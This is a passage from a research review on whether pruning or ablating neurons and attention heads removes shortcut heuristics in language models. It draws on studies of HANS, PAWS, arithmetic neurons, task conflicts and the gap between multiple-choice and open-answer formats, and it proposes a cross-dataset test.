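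### Heads that serve both the shortcut and its correction

Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that relied entirely on the shortcut. If the 12 sparser subnetworks had kept heads at random, they would be expected to share 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008, heads. Four heads attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, so they seem to detect overlap. Others attend to neighbouring words or to the token that separates the two sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the "heuristic core".

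These look like ideal candidates for removal. The next table shows how ablating some of them affected the full model's accuracy. "Phrase" refers to pairs such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" and "The banker stopped the actor". The last two columns concern clauses after "if" and after verbs such as "believed".

| Ablated head | MNLI | Swap | Phrase | If | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
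| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Average head outside the core | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| The three heads above together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
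| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

Ablating the early heads made the model rely more on the shortcut, probably because later heads build on the early heads' output. To detect that the doctor advises someone in one sentence and is advised in the other, a model first has to match "doctor" across the two sentences. It will get the right answer if it then compares the doctor's roles, but will answer "entailment" if it stops at the match.

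The training history fits this account. The same nine heads were already in the subnetworks from just before the model began to handle misleading pairs. As the model improved on those pairs, the smallest subnetwork that could match its accuracy on them grew. That subnetwork should have shrunk if the model had switched from a shortcut to a separate, more compact solution, as small networks sometimes do on arithmetic puzzles.

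Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that ablating the heuristic components can't make the model more robust, but their own table suggests that this is too strong. Removing head 11 in layer 8 lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on MNLI and raised it in all four HANS categories, as removing a shortcut should. Removing head 10 in layer 10 added 8 points on clauses after "if" and 5 on clauses after verbs. Both heads are late in the network, like the label heads that carried actors' names to the answer in film reviews. It may be safer to remove a late head that turns overlap into "entailment" than an early head that detects the overlap. However, "not entailed" is the right answer to every HANS pair in the table, so a slight general shift towards that answer could also explain these gains.

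The results on paraphrases were similar but weaker. A BERT model trained on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora, got only 14.8% of the non-equivalent PAWS pairs right. Ablating head 0 in layer 4 lowered this to 3.3%, while ablating one head in a late layer raised it to 17.1%.

RoBERTa also gave subnetworks with similar MNLI scores but very different HANS scores, from 46.0% to 87.0% on swapped nouns. Ablating a single shared head did less damage than in BERT. The largest drop was 19 points, on the "phrase" pairs.

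GPT-2 Small, the only one of the three models that predicts the next token as current language models do, fits the account least well. It did so poorly on HANS that Bhaskar and colleagues could use only one misleading category, clauses after "if". Ablating some of its 12 shared heads lowered accuracy on that category by up to 13 points, but ablating others raised it. Ablating head 11 in layer 4 helped a little. It raised accuracy on the category from 47.4% to 54.5%, while lowering it by 1.1 points on MNLI and by almost nothing on two categories where "entailment" is correct. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 contains shortcuts towards "contradiction" as well as "entailment", so removing some heads would raise accuracy and removing others would lower it.

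### Masks trained against a shortcut

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, also froze a fine-tuned BERT and learned what to remove, but their mask could remove any individual weight, and they used a weak model to estimate which training examples a shortcut could solve. The weak model was either a very small BERT with two layers or a normal one trained on only 500 to 2,000 examples. If the weak model gets an example right, a shortcut is probably enough to solve it, so the example counts for less when training the mask.

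The table shows their results with the two-layer weak model. The ordinary mask used no signal, and the last row comes from retraining BERT with the same signal instead of masking it.

| | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS, all pairs | PAWS, not equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 84.4 | 62.0 | 92.1 | 44.3 | 23.4 |
| Ordinary mask | 83.2 | 64.2 | 90.9 | 37.6 | 16.4 |
| Mask with signal | 82.2 | 67.9 | 89.6 | 44.3 | 28.6 |
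| Retraining with signal | 83.0 | 67.8 | 88.8 | 43.5 | 27.2 |

On HANS, the mask with the signal gained about six points and did as well as retraining, but it lost two points on MNLI. Without the signal, the mask gained only two points on HANS and did serious harm on PAWS.

On PAWS, the mask with the signal raised accuracy by five points on non-equivalent pairs but not overall, so accuracy on equivalent pairs must have fallen. The mask may only have made the model more likely to answer "not equivalent" on this test, which is why accuracy needs checking for both answers. Meissner and colleagues report only total accuracy for HANS, but since half of its pairs are entailments, a shift from one answer to the other would raise the total only if the model could tell the two kinds of pair apart better than its original decisions suggested.

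A mask against one shortcut can strengthen another. In MNLI, words such as "not" predict the label "contradiction". On pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, the mask with the signal lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 74.0%. When Meissner and colleagues took the signal from a model that sees only the second sentence, accuracy on these pairs rose slightly, to 79.0%, but the HANS score was no better than with the ordinary mask. On fact-checking, the third task they tried, none of the masks changed accuracy on the adversarial test by more than a point.

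Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, named the shortcut directly. For HANS and PAWS, they trained a simple classifier on measures of word overlap and multiplied its probabilities by BERT's during training, a method known as product of experts. Suppose BERT gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, with two answers to choose from. The usual loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51. If the overlap classifier gives the correct answer 0.9, the combined probability is:

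(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

The loss is then 0.07. If overlap is misleading and the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, the combined probability is 0.14 and the loss is 1.95. Training therefore concentrates on examples where overlap is misleading. Masks learned this way could remove up to 70% of the weights in BERT's transformer layers while keeping at least 95% of its ordinary accuracy. They also did better on HANS and PAWS than both the full model and masks learned without the classifier.

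When Liu and colleagues added HANS training examples to the search for a mask, the masked BERT reached nearly 100% on the HANS test. They take this as evidence that a biased BERT contains an almost unbiased subnetwork. But HANS is generated from just 30 templates, and the mask may partly have learned those. Choosing which of 84 million weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. In the same study, masks applied to a BERT that had never been fine-tuned matched the accuracy of a fine-tuned one. A mask can therefore create a solution that the full model wasn't using, so its success doesn't show that a shortcut had been suppressing better reasoning.

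### Differences between the designs

| Study | What the mask could remove | Signal about the shortcut | Data used to learn the mask | Misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | heads and whole MLP layers | none | MNLI or QQP | mostly worse |
| Meissner and colleagues | single weights | a weak model's predictions | MNLI, QQP or fact-checking data | better on HANS, mixed elsewhere |
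| Liu and colleagues, main experiments | single weights | a classifier using known shortcuts | the same three kinds of data | better |
| Liu and colleagues, upper bound | single weights | correct answers to adversarial examples | the above plus HANS | nearly perfect on HANS |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bhaskar and colleagues removed what BERT could do without on MNLI, where misleading pairs are rare, so their search could discard the components that handle those pairs with little penalty. The other two teams made those pairs count for more. The size of the units may matter too, since a head that detects overlap could contain some weights used only for the shortcut. Meissner and colleagues' result with an ordinary mask suggests that small units are not enough without a signal that emphasizes misleading pairs. None of the three teams used such a signal to learn a mask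 over whole heads, which would show whether the signal is enough without small units.

DSM pruning is closer to the first row of the table because it also has no signal about any shortcut, although it targets the highest-scoring units instead of the dispensable ones. The Bhaskar result is a reason for caution about this combination, but it doesn't show what happens when neurons are removed, because the search never removed an MLP layer, even though it could have.

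Even a good signal can't help a model that has learned nothing better than the heuristic, as with some of Chou and Hoang's one-layer transformers. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) gives an extreme example, a network trained on images of digits in which the background colour revealed the digit 99.9% of the time. On images without this cue, the network scored 10%, the same as guessing, and its best subnetwork reached only 15.7%. A rival method that used unbiased training images to search for a subnetwork also failed.

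### Strengthening the sound components

Evidence from computer code is more favourable to the idea behind DSM pruning. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, unfinished lines of Python that needed one to four closing parentheses. They checked which of the four possible answer tokens each attention head and MLP neuron promoted most. In CodeLlama 7B, one late attention head was right nearly 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model, so other components were evidently outweighing that head in some cases.

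Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable components by between 1.1 and 2 instead of removing the faulty ones. This raised some models' accuracy on the parentheses task from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability. The same method raised accuracy on arithmetic by up to 20 points. The training and test prompts for the parentheses task differed only in a three-digit number, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on unfamiliar code. It does show that a model can give the wrong answer even when one of its components identifies the right one.

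The study also found a reason deleting faulty neurons could backfire. One CodeLlama neuron has a negative activation when the answer is a single parenthesis and a positive one when the answer is four, and it supports the correct token in both cases. But when its activation is positive, it also promotes three parentheses, which is wrong. Deleting the neuron to remove that error would also remove its support for both correct answers.

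Strengthening components has had a much smaller effect on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) multiplied the output of certain attention heads in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, by 1.5. These heads link a displaced word, such as "what" in "What did the judge see?", to its place in the sentence. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.3% to 54.9%.

### Arithmetic from a bag of heuristics

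In the BERT experiments, sound reasoning builds on shallow features. In arithmetic, shallow features may be most of what there is. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the important neurons, they used activation patching with values from another sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If r is the original answer, r′ the other answer, and P and P* the probabilities before and after the replacement, the neuron's effect is:

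E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

If the replacement halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38, E is 1. In the second half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.4%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on these arithmetic problems. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, is most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to answer with a number in that range.

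Several such neurons together can pick out the answer to a subtraction, though none of them can subtract. Suppose one neuron promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. All three promote 158 and no other number. Without the first neuron, 158 ties with 8, 38, 68 and many others.

Setting all the neurons for one pattern to zero lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points from 95%. Accuracy fell less on sums that didn't fit. Removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each sum, brought Pythia 6.9B's accuracy close to zero.

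These neurons are shallow, but the patterns they use are not spurious. If a result lies between 150 and 180, every number outside that range is wrong, whichever dataset the question comes from. A method that looks for neurons with simple triggers and strong effects on the answer would still find them, and removing them would destroy the model's ability to do arithmetic. The model's mistakes are not evidence of harmful neurons either. On average, sums that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

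The term "heuristic" is open to dispute. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examined a small sample of neurons in Llama 3 8B and suggests that they may be parts of circuits that calculate the units, tens and hundreds separately, which would make them steps in a more orderly method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) avoids this problem by defining heuristics from the task before looking inside the model, then testing whether they predict the model's behaviour better than the correct rule does. This order is safer for claims about spurious correlations because almost any neuron will look like a heuristic when examined alone.

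Arithmetic neurons also work across problem formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. Llama 3 8B got 75% of multiplications right as symbols, 65% as word problems and 97% as code. Despite these differences, a core of 50 to 100 neurons per layer overlapped strongly between formats, and ablating the shared neurons did far more damage than ablating random ones.

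When the model solved an arithmetic problem in one format but failed in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations come from layers where the answer is already partly formed, so copying them may supply the answer rather than repair the calculation. Still, the failures appear to come from the input these neurons receive in the harder format, which pruning the neurons would not fix.

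### Evidence from larger and newer models

The arithmetic results extend to a model with 70 billion parameters, but the experiments with masks on HANS and PAWS all used BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. The main BERT model has only about 110 million parameters, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with seven billion or more may generalise differently.

Larger models struggle with HANS, though not necessarily because of the same shortcuts. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% with no worked examples and 73.2% with several. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, with better results at larger sizes. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on two trillion tokens, and it stayed at chance on both HANS and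 MNLI. Because it couldn't do the ordinary version of the task, a shortcut doesn't explain its failure on the adversarial version. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), which tested large models on six kinds of shortcut, including the three in HANS, concludes that worked examples alone are not enough to overcome them and suggests prompting models to reason step by step.

Models that reason step by step are also harder to prune. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that the effects of single units cancel out in these models, which made it impossible to attribute importance to groups smaller than about 100 neurons. Neurons that matter for reasoning were indistinguishable from neurons that matter in general. Pruning based on scores for the answer token, the kind of target Ali and colleagues use, ruined reasoning accuracy but hardly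 affected how well the models predicted ordinary text.

None of these studies tests DSM pruning on an adversarial set. The experiment would take little extra work, because Ali and colleagues have already pruned four models for natural language inference. Running those models on both halves of HANS before and after pruning, with a few worked examples in the prompt, would show whether the removed neurons had been biasing them towards "entailment" because of shared words.

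## Theory and cross-task tests: why removal can help one task and harm another

A trained model might do better without some of its parts even if those parts don't implement a shortcut. The same weights serve many tasks, so a unit that one task needs may interfere with another. Removing it would then raise accuracy on the second task, even though the unit is part of a sound method for the first. Recent work shows that helpful removals are easy to find in small language models, and a toy model shows how ordinary training could produce units whose removal helps.

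### Removing up to three attention heads

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, asked whether removing a few attention heads can improve a model on a given task without further training. They tested three models with about three billion parameters on four tasks: sums (Arithmetic), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and writing short Python programs (MBPP). For each model and task, they searched as follows:

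1. Zero each head on its own and measure accuracy on a discovery set.
2. Keep the ten heads whose removal helped most.
3. On the same discovery set, try every combination of one, two or three of these heads (175 in all).
4. Fix the best combination and measure its effect on separate test examples.

The discovery set had 2,000 examples (374 for MBPP), so the search avoids most of the problems of selecting with ten examples. The table gives test accuracy in percent before and after removal.

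| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 70.40 → 83.50 | 82.57 → 84.92 | 75.75 → 77.05 | 50.40 → 52.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.50 → 90.90 | 80.21 → 82.35 | 75.02 → 76.66 | 60.40 → 62.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.00 → 74.30 | 78.72 → 81.25 | 71.64 → 73.78 | 47.80 → 53.00 |

All 12 results improved, though some individual gains could be noise. If removal changes 10% of the answers, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.10/n), where n is the number of test questions. That is 0.6 points for BoolQ's 3,270 questions and 1.4 points for MBPP's 500 problems. By this estimate, the BoolQ gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points are unlikely to be noise, but the MBPP gains of 1.6 and 1.8 points would not be convincing on their own.

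Nguyen and colleagues report only total accuracy on BoolQ, so the gains there could come from the loss of a preference for "yes" or "no". That can't explain Llama's 5.2-point gain on MBPP, where the model has to write a working program, although tidier formatting might.

They report no comparison with random heads, but an earlier study by an overlapping team gives a rough idea of the effect of removing them. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on Arithmetic changed by less than one point on average, but with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. With that much variation, a search through hundreds of heads should find some whose removal helps. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found such heads in a translation model. Only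 eight of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the translations scored higher.

### A toy model of two conflicting tasks

To show how training could leave such heads in place, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a very small attention model that learns two tasks at once. The inputs are three numbers, U, V and W, each equally likely to be +1 or −1.

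- In task A, the model sees U and V, and the right answer is b × V.
- In task B, the model sees U and W, and the right answer is a × U + c × W.

Task A should ignore U, while task B needs it with weight a. The model predicts w₀U + w₁V + w₂W, with zero in place of the number it doesn't see. Its average squared errors are:

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

Training on both tasks equally can get w₁ and w₂ exactly right, but w₀ ends up halfway between 0 and a. Let a = 2 and b = c = 3, so the trained weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ are 1, 3 and 3. If all the inputs are +1, the model outputs 4 on both tasks, but the correct outputs are 3 on task A and 5 on task B. The squared error on each task is 1 for this and every other input.

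| | Weight on U | Error on A | Error on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit holding U removed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removal makes the model perfect on task A but doubles its total error. The trained weights were already the best possible for this kind of model, so a removal that improves one task doesn't mean that training went wrong.

### How a feature ends up in one head

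The toy model has three attention heads, and training fixes only the sum of their weights. If each head held a third of every weight, removing one would leave total weights of 2/3, 2 and 2. The error on task A would rise from 1 to 1.44, because the model would also lose part of the useful weight on V. Removal helps in this example only if U is concentrated in a head that doesn't also hold V.

The first of the paper's two main theorems shows that training produces this concentration. A head's weight on a feature is o × v × tanh(q × k), where the four numbers come from the head's output, value, query and key matrices. While all four are small, each grows at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the other three, so growth is very slow at first and then very fast. A head whose four numbers start twice as large as another's needs only about a quarter of the time to grow large. For each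 feature, one head therefore grows first and fits the feature, which removes the error that would have made the other heads grow. If the starting values have scale α, the other heads' weights on that feature never exceed a constant times α⁴. Each of the three heads is equally likely to be the one that fits a given feature, independently of the other features.

The second theorem follows from counting cases. With probability (2/3)² = 4/9, the head that holds U holds neither V nor W. Removing it then lowers the error on task A by a²/4 and raises the error on task B by 3a²/4, apart from terms of order α⁴. With a = 2, these changes are 1 and 3, as in the table. With probability 2/9, the head holds U and W but not V, and removing it helps task A just as much but harms task B more. Together, these cases show that a removal that helps task A exists with probability at least 2/3.

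The proofs assume that the model receives the features already separated, that its weight matrices are diagonal (so features can't mix), that the starting weights are tiny, and that training follows the exact gradient without noise. The conflict also depends on the prediction being linear. W is zero in task A and ±1 in task B, so a model that could multiply U by W² would use U only in task B and make no errors on either task. The prompt usually identifies the task, so a language model has less need for a compromise between tasks. Nguyen and colleagues present their result as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains the gains in the three language models.

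### Conflict without a spurious correlation

The toy model contains no spurious correlations. U is unrelated to the right answer in task A and is part of the correct rule in task B. Removing the head that holds U still improves accuracy on new examples of task A. Ali and colleagues treat this kind of improvement as evidence that their neurons exploit spurious correlations, but the toy model shows that it can occur without them. The head is useful in one domain and harmful in another, so it fits the name "domain-specific mechanism" better than the explanation they give for that name. The toy model also suggests that removal may make a model more specialised, whereas Ali and colleagues expect it to generalise better.

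Real models contain conflicts of this sort. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models prompts that contradict what they have learned, such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about the capital of France. They found late attention heads that recall the answer from training ("memory heads") and others that copy it from the prompt ("context heads"). Pruning one kind makes the model rely more on the other source. Across eight models, it could raise the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Neither kind of head relies on an accidental pattern, but pruning context heads would still improve accuracy on a test with misleading passages and lower it on reading comprehension, where the passage is supposed to supply the answer.

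*Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) identified attention heads that cause interference between languages in multilingual models. Removing them improved performance in a chosen target language by as much as 24.7%.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) studies three code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, ranking their attention heads by how well each head's attention patterns predict whether the model's next token will be right. Zeroing a few of the top-ranked heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, while zeroing several hundred made every previously correct prediction wrong. The paper suggests a related explanation for the gains, in which several circuits compete to produce the answer and removing a few heads settles the competition. But gains appeared whether the heads' patterns were associated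 with correct predictions or with errors, which is hard to reconcile with the existence of a distinct group of harmful heads.

The size of that gain also depends on the test. The model had originally got half of the 2,000 test predictions wrong. Suppose the removal corrected 371 of those and spoiled 100 of the 1,000 correct ones, for a net gain of 271. At the same rates, a model that is right 80% of the time in ordinary use would gain 7.4 percentage points of accuracy from the corrections and lose 8 from the new errors.

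### Do the effects carry over to other datasets?

Nguyen and colleagues do not report testing the heads they chose for one task on any other. The best evidence on how far such effects extend to other tasks comes from removals that hurt performance. Bair and colleagues looked for heads that a task depends on by zeroing random groups of heads, measuring accuracy each time and estimating how much each head contributed to the drop. They then removed the five most important heads from Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on the dataset used for the search and on others. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. "General" is the average of HellaSwag, BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

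| Heads found on | Tested on | Change | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | −67.2 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | −37.2 | −0.2 |
| MBPP | MBPP | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| MBPP | HumanEval (programming) | −15.9 | −0.7 |

Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6 points. The selected heads evidently matter for mathematics or programming in general rather than for one dataset's quirks. The effects of single heads carry over between datasets for the same task, though less reliably. Michel and colleagues removed one head at a time from BERT and from their translation model, and tested each model on an ordinary dataset and on one with text from different sources. The effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5.

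Removing the same component can harm one task and help another. In Qwen2.5 7B, Bair and colleagues found a head in the first layer whose removal lowered accuracy by about 40 points on mathematics and 43 on programming, but raised the average score for rhyming and swearing by 21 points. This gain may not reflect better language skills, because the swearing score counts profanities in the model's replies to 12 prompts, and removing such heads often makes models repeat themselves, which could inflate the count. Li and colleagues found a cleaner trade-off in their neuron experiments, where edits that improved performance on sentiment tasks reduced it on commonsense tasks, and vice versa.

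A second dataset is a weak test if it shares the format of the first. In the two smaller Llama 3.2 models, Bair and colleagues found single attention heads whose removal lowered accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing, on both MMLU and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Yet the average over HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge hardly changed. These heads seem to matter more for a particular style of question than for any subject. Removing a different unit could similarly improve performance on only one style of question, and the gain would appear on every test in that style.

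### Choosing an answer and producing one

All six DSM benchmarks ask the model to choose from a few fixed answers, but people mostly use language models to write free-form answers. Studies of ordinary pruning show that it can harm one of these abilities more than the other.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted half the weights of Qwen3 8B with WANDA, a standard pruning method, and compared the model's answers to the same questions before and after. The questions came from TyDiQA, which asks about short passages in many languages. In the open format, the model wrote its answer without seeing any options. In an intermediate format, the prompt listed the correct answer with three wrong ones, and the model wrote its choice. In the multiple-choice format, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the four answers and counted the most probable as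 its choice.

To compare formats, they divided each fall in accuracy by the most the model could have lost before it was only guessing. Multiple-choice accuracy, for example, fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost 3.2 of a possible 65 points, a normalised drop of about 0.05. The average normalised drop was 0.05 for multiple choice, 0.10 when the prompt listed the answers, and 0.21 for open answers. Of the questions that the original model got right in both multiple-choice and open form, there were 28% where the pruned model could still pick the right option but not produce the answer. That share was 12% in English and 50% in Bengali.

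When the model missed the correct answer, that answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens. With the model always choosing its most likely token, accuracy on a subset of the questions fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten random attempts barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

Some of the measured loss reflects a change in wording. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as an error because it doesn't contain the reference answer, though it is only less precise. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5, which is consistent with much of the problem being how to phrase the answer. The pattern appeared in Mistral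 7B and Phi-3-mini, but in the smaller Qwen3 models, performance fell at least as much on multiple-choice questions as on open-answer ones.

A model's multiple-choice score can even rise while its writing gets worse. He, Sun and colleagues removed whole layers from an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026). The averages below cover five multiple-choice tests and five tests that require the model to write an answer or a program.

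| Mistral 7B | Multiple choice | Written answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| 8 attention layers removed | 69.8 | 13.2 | 36.2 |
| 8 MLP layers removed | 64.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Removing eight attention layers harmed the model's written answers but not its multiple-choice results. He and colleagues explain that a multiple-choice question depends on comparing a few logits once, whereas a written answer depends on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every step. Softmax can turn small changes in the logits into large changes in those probabilities, and each wrong token becomes part of the text that the model continues. If pruning gave every token a 0.5% chance of ruining a solution, only 37% of 200-token solutions would remain intact.

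Two other studies fit this picture. *ShortOPD* (2026) also finds that pruning does less damage to multiple choice than to written answers. Its method for repairing pruned models beats a rival method by 0.9 to 2.1 points on multiple choice and by 6.4 to 9.0 points on written answers. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) measures how many attempts a pruned model needs to solve nearly as many competition problems as the original. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B consists partly of "experts", blocks that it uses for only some tokens. The original model needs 20 attempts per problem to reach 90% of its own maximum. With half of the experts removed it needs 22, and with 80% removed it needs 1,319.

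DSM pruning removes only about 1% of a model's neurons, so it should do much less general damage than any of this. But the neurons it selects may include format neurons, which promote all the permitted answers equally. Removing a format neuron makes no difference if the test only compares "yes" with "no". When the model has to write its answer, though, a token that isn't a permitted answer may get the highest probability.

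### Removing neurons that other tasks use

If neurons that serve other tasks get in the way, removing them should help. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, came close to testing this with four Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming. They recorded each neuron's average absolute activation on the model's own task and on two others, reading comprehension and everyday conversation. They then gave each neuron a selectivity score:

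S = (mean activation on own task − mean activation on other tasks) / standard deviation

They removed the lowest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from every layer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for the mathematics models and on HumanEval for the programming models.

| Neurons removed | Maths 7B | Maths 1.5B | Code 7B | Code 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
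| 5% | 93.3 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 47.6 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 15% | 89.2 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 38.4 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 30% | 68.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 19.5 |

Accuracy fell at every step in every model, so the neurons that favour other tasks were not, on balance, reducing accuracy. This is only mild evidence against the conflict explanation, because earlier training had already specialised these models and the score measures a neuron's activity rather than its effect on the answer. A neuron that is very active in conversation and fairly active in mathematics gets a low score even if both tasks depend on it.

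Siam and colleagues place the limit of safe pruning at about 15% to 20%, beyond which accuracy falls faster and models increasingly fail to stop writing. In the table, the limit seems to vary a good deal between models. The larger mathematics model holds up fairly well until 25%, where it scores 82.9%, while the smaller programming model loses 15 points at the first pruning step. The 15% to 20% range also doesn't transfer directly to DSM pruning, which prunes a single layer.

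They also did the reverse and removed the neurons with the highest selectivity. With about 10% removed, accuracy on the model's own task collapsed completely, while its replies in reading comprehension and conversation stayed relatively similar to the original replies. This similarity does not measure accuracy, but the result shows how narrow the damage can be. Checking a few unrelated tasks could easily miss the ability that removal destroys.

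### Designing a cross-dataset test

Nobody has yet reported the experiment that would show whether the gains from DSM pruning carry over to other uses. It would start by choosing neurons on one dataset, with separate examples for scoring the neurons, selecting the layer and measuring the result. The researchers would then leave the pruned model unchanged and test it on:

- another dataset for the same task, including examples where the suspected cue points to the wrong answer;
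- other tasks, some with the same answer options and some without;
- the original questions, rewritten so that the model has to produce the answer itself.

The possible explanations for a gain make different predictions about these tests.

| Reason for the original gain | Same task, new dataset | Other tasks | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost a shortcut | up where the cue misleads, down where it helps | little change unless they share the cue | up |
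| The model lost a preference for certain answers | up if the options and their balance are similar | up or down, depending on the options | little change |
| Two tasks were in conflict | up, whether or not the cue misleads | down on tasks that need the removed neurons | up |

Examples with a misleading cue matter most for telling a shortcut from a conflict between tasks. A new dataset that contains the same cue would not be enough. The reduced BERT models built by Bhaskar and colleagues nearly matched one another on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. The other tasks must be chosen just as carefully, because a conflict will go unnoticed unless the test includes the task that uses the removed neurons.

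Each test should also include random neurons from the same layers, chosen through the same search. Each test needs several thousand questions to detect a two-point gain reliably. If pruning changes 10% of the answers, the standard error with 4,000 questions is 0.5 points.

Part of this experiment would need no new search, because Ali and colleagues already have 23 pruned models, each made for one benchmark, and could test each one on the others. SST-2 and SST-5 are especially useful to compare because they test the same skill with different labels. If pruning for SST-2 makes the model better at recognizing sentiment, SST-5 accuracy should rise too. Nguyen and colleagues could also remove the attention heads they identified and test the models on other tasks. If a conflict between tasks explains SmolLM3's 13-point gain in arithmetic, removing those heads should make the model worse at something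 else.

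## Suppressing features or retraining instead of removing neurons

Pruning a neuron removes everything the neuron does, so it is a crude way to remove a shortcut if neurons serve several purposes. Researchers disagree about how many purposes a typical neuron has, and the disagreement grew stronger in late 2026. Some teams suppress units finer than neurons, while others change how the model learns instead of editing its parts after training. Most of these alternatives have passed tests on data where the shortcut fails, but no one has yet tested DSM pruning on such data. Unlike DSM pruning, however, they all require some information about the shortcut.

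### How many jobs does a neuron have?

In Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. This works as long as the concepts rarely interfere with each other. If this explanation is right, deleting a neuron that carries a shortcut would also delete unrelated computation.

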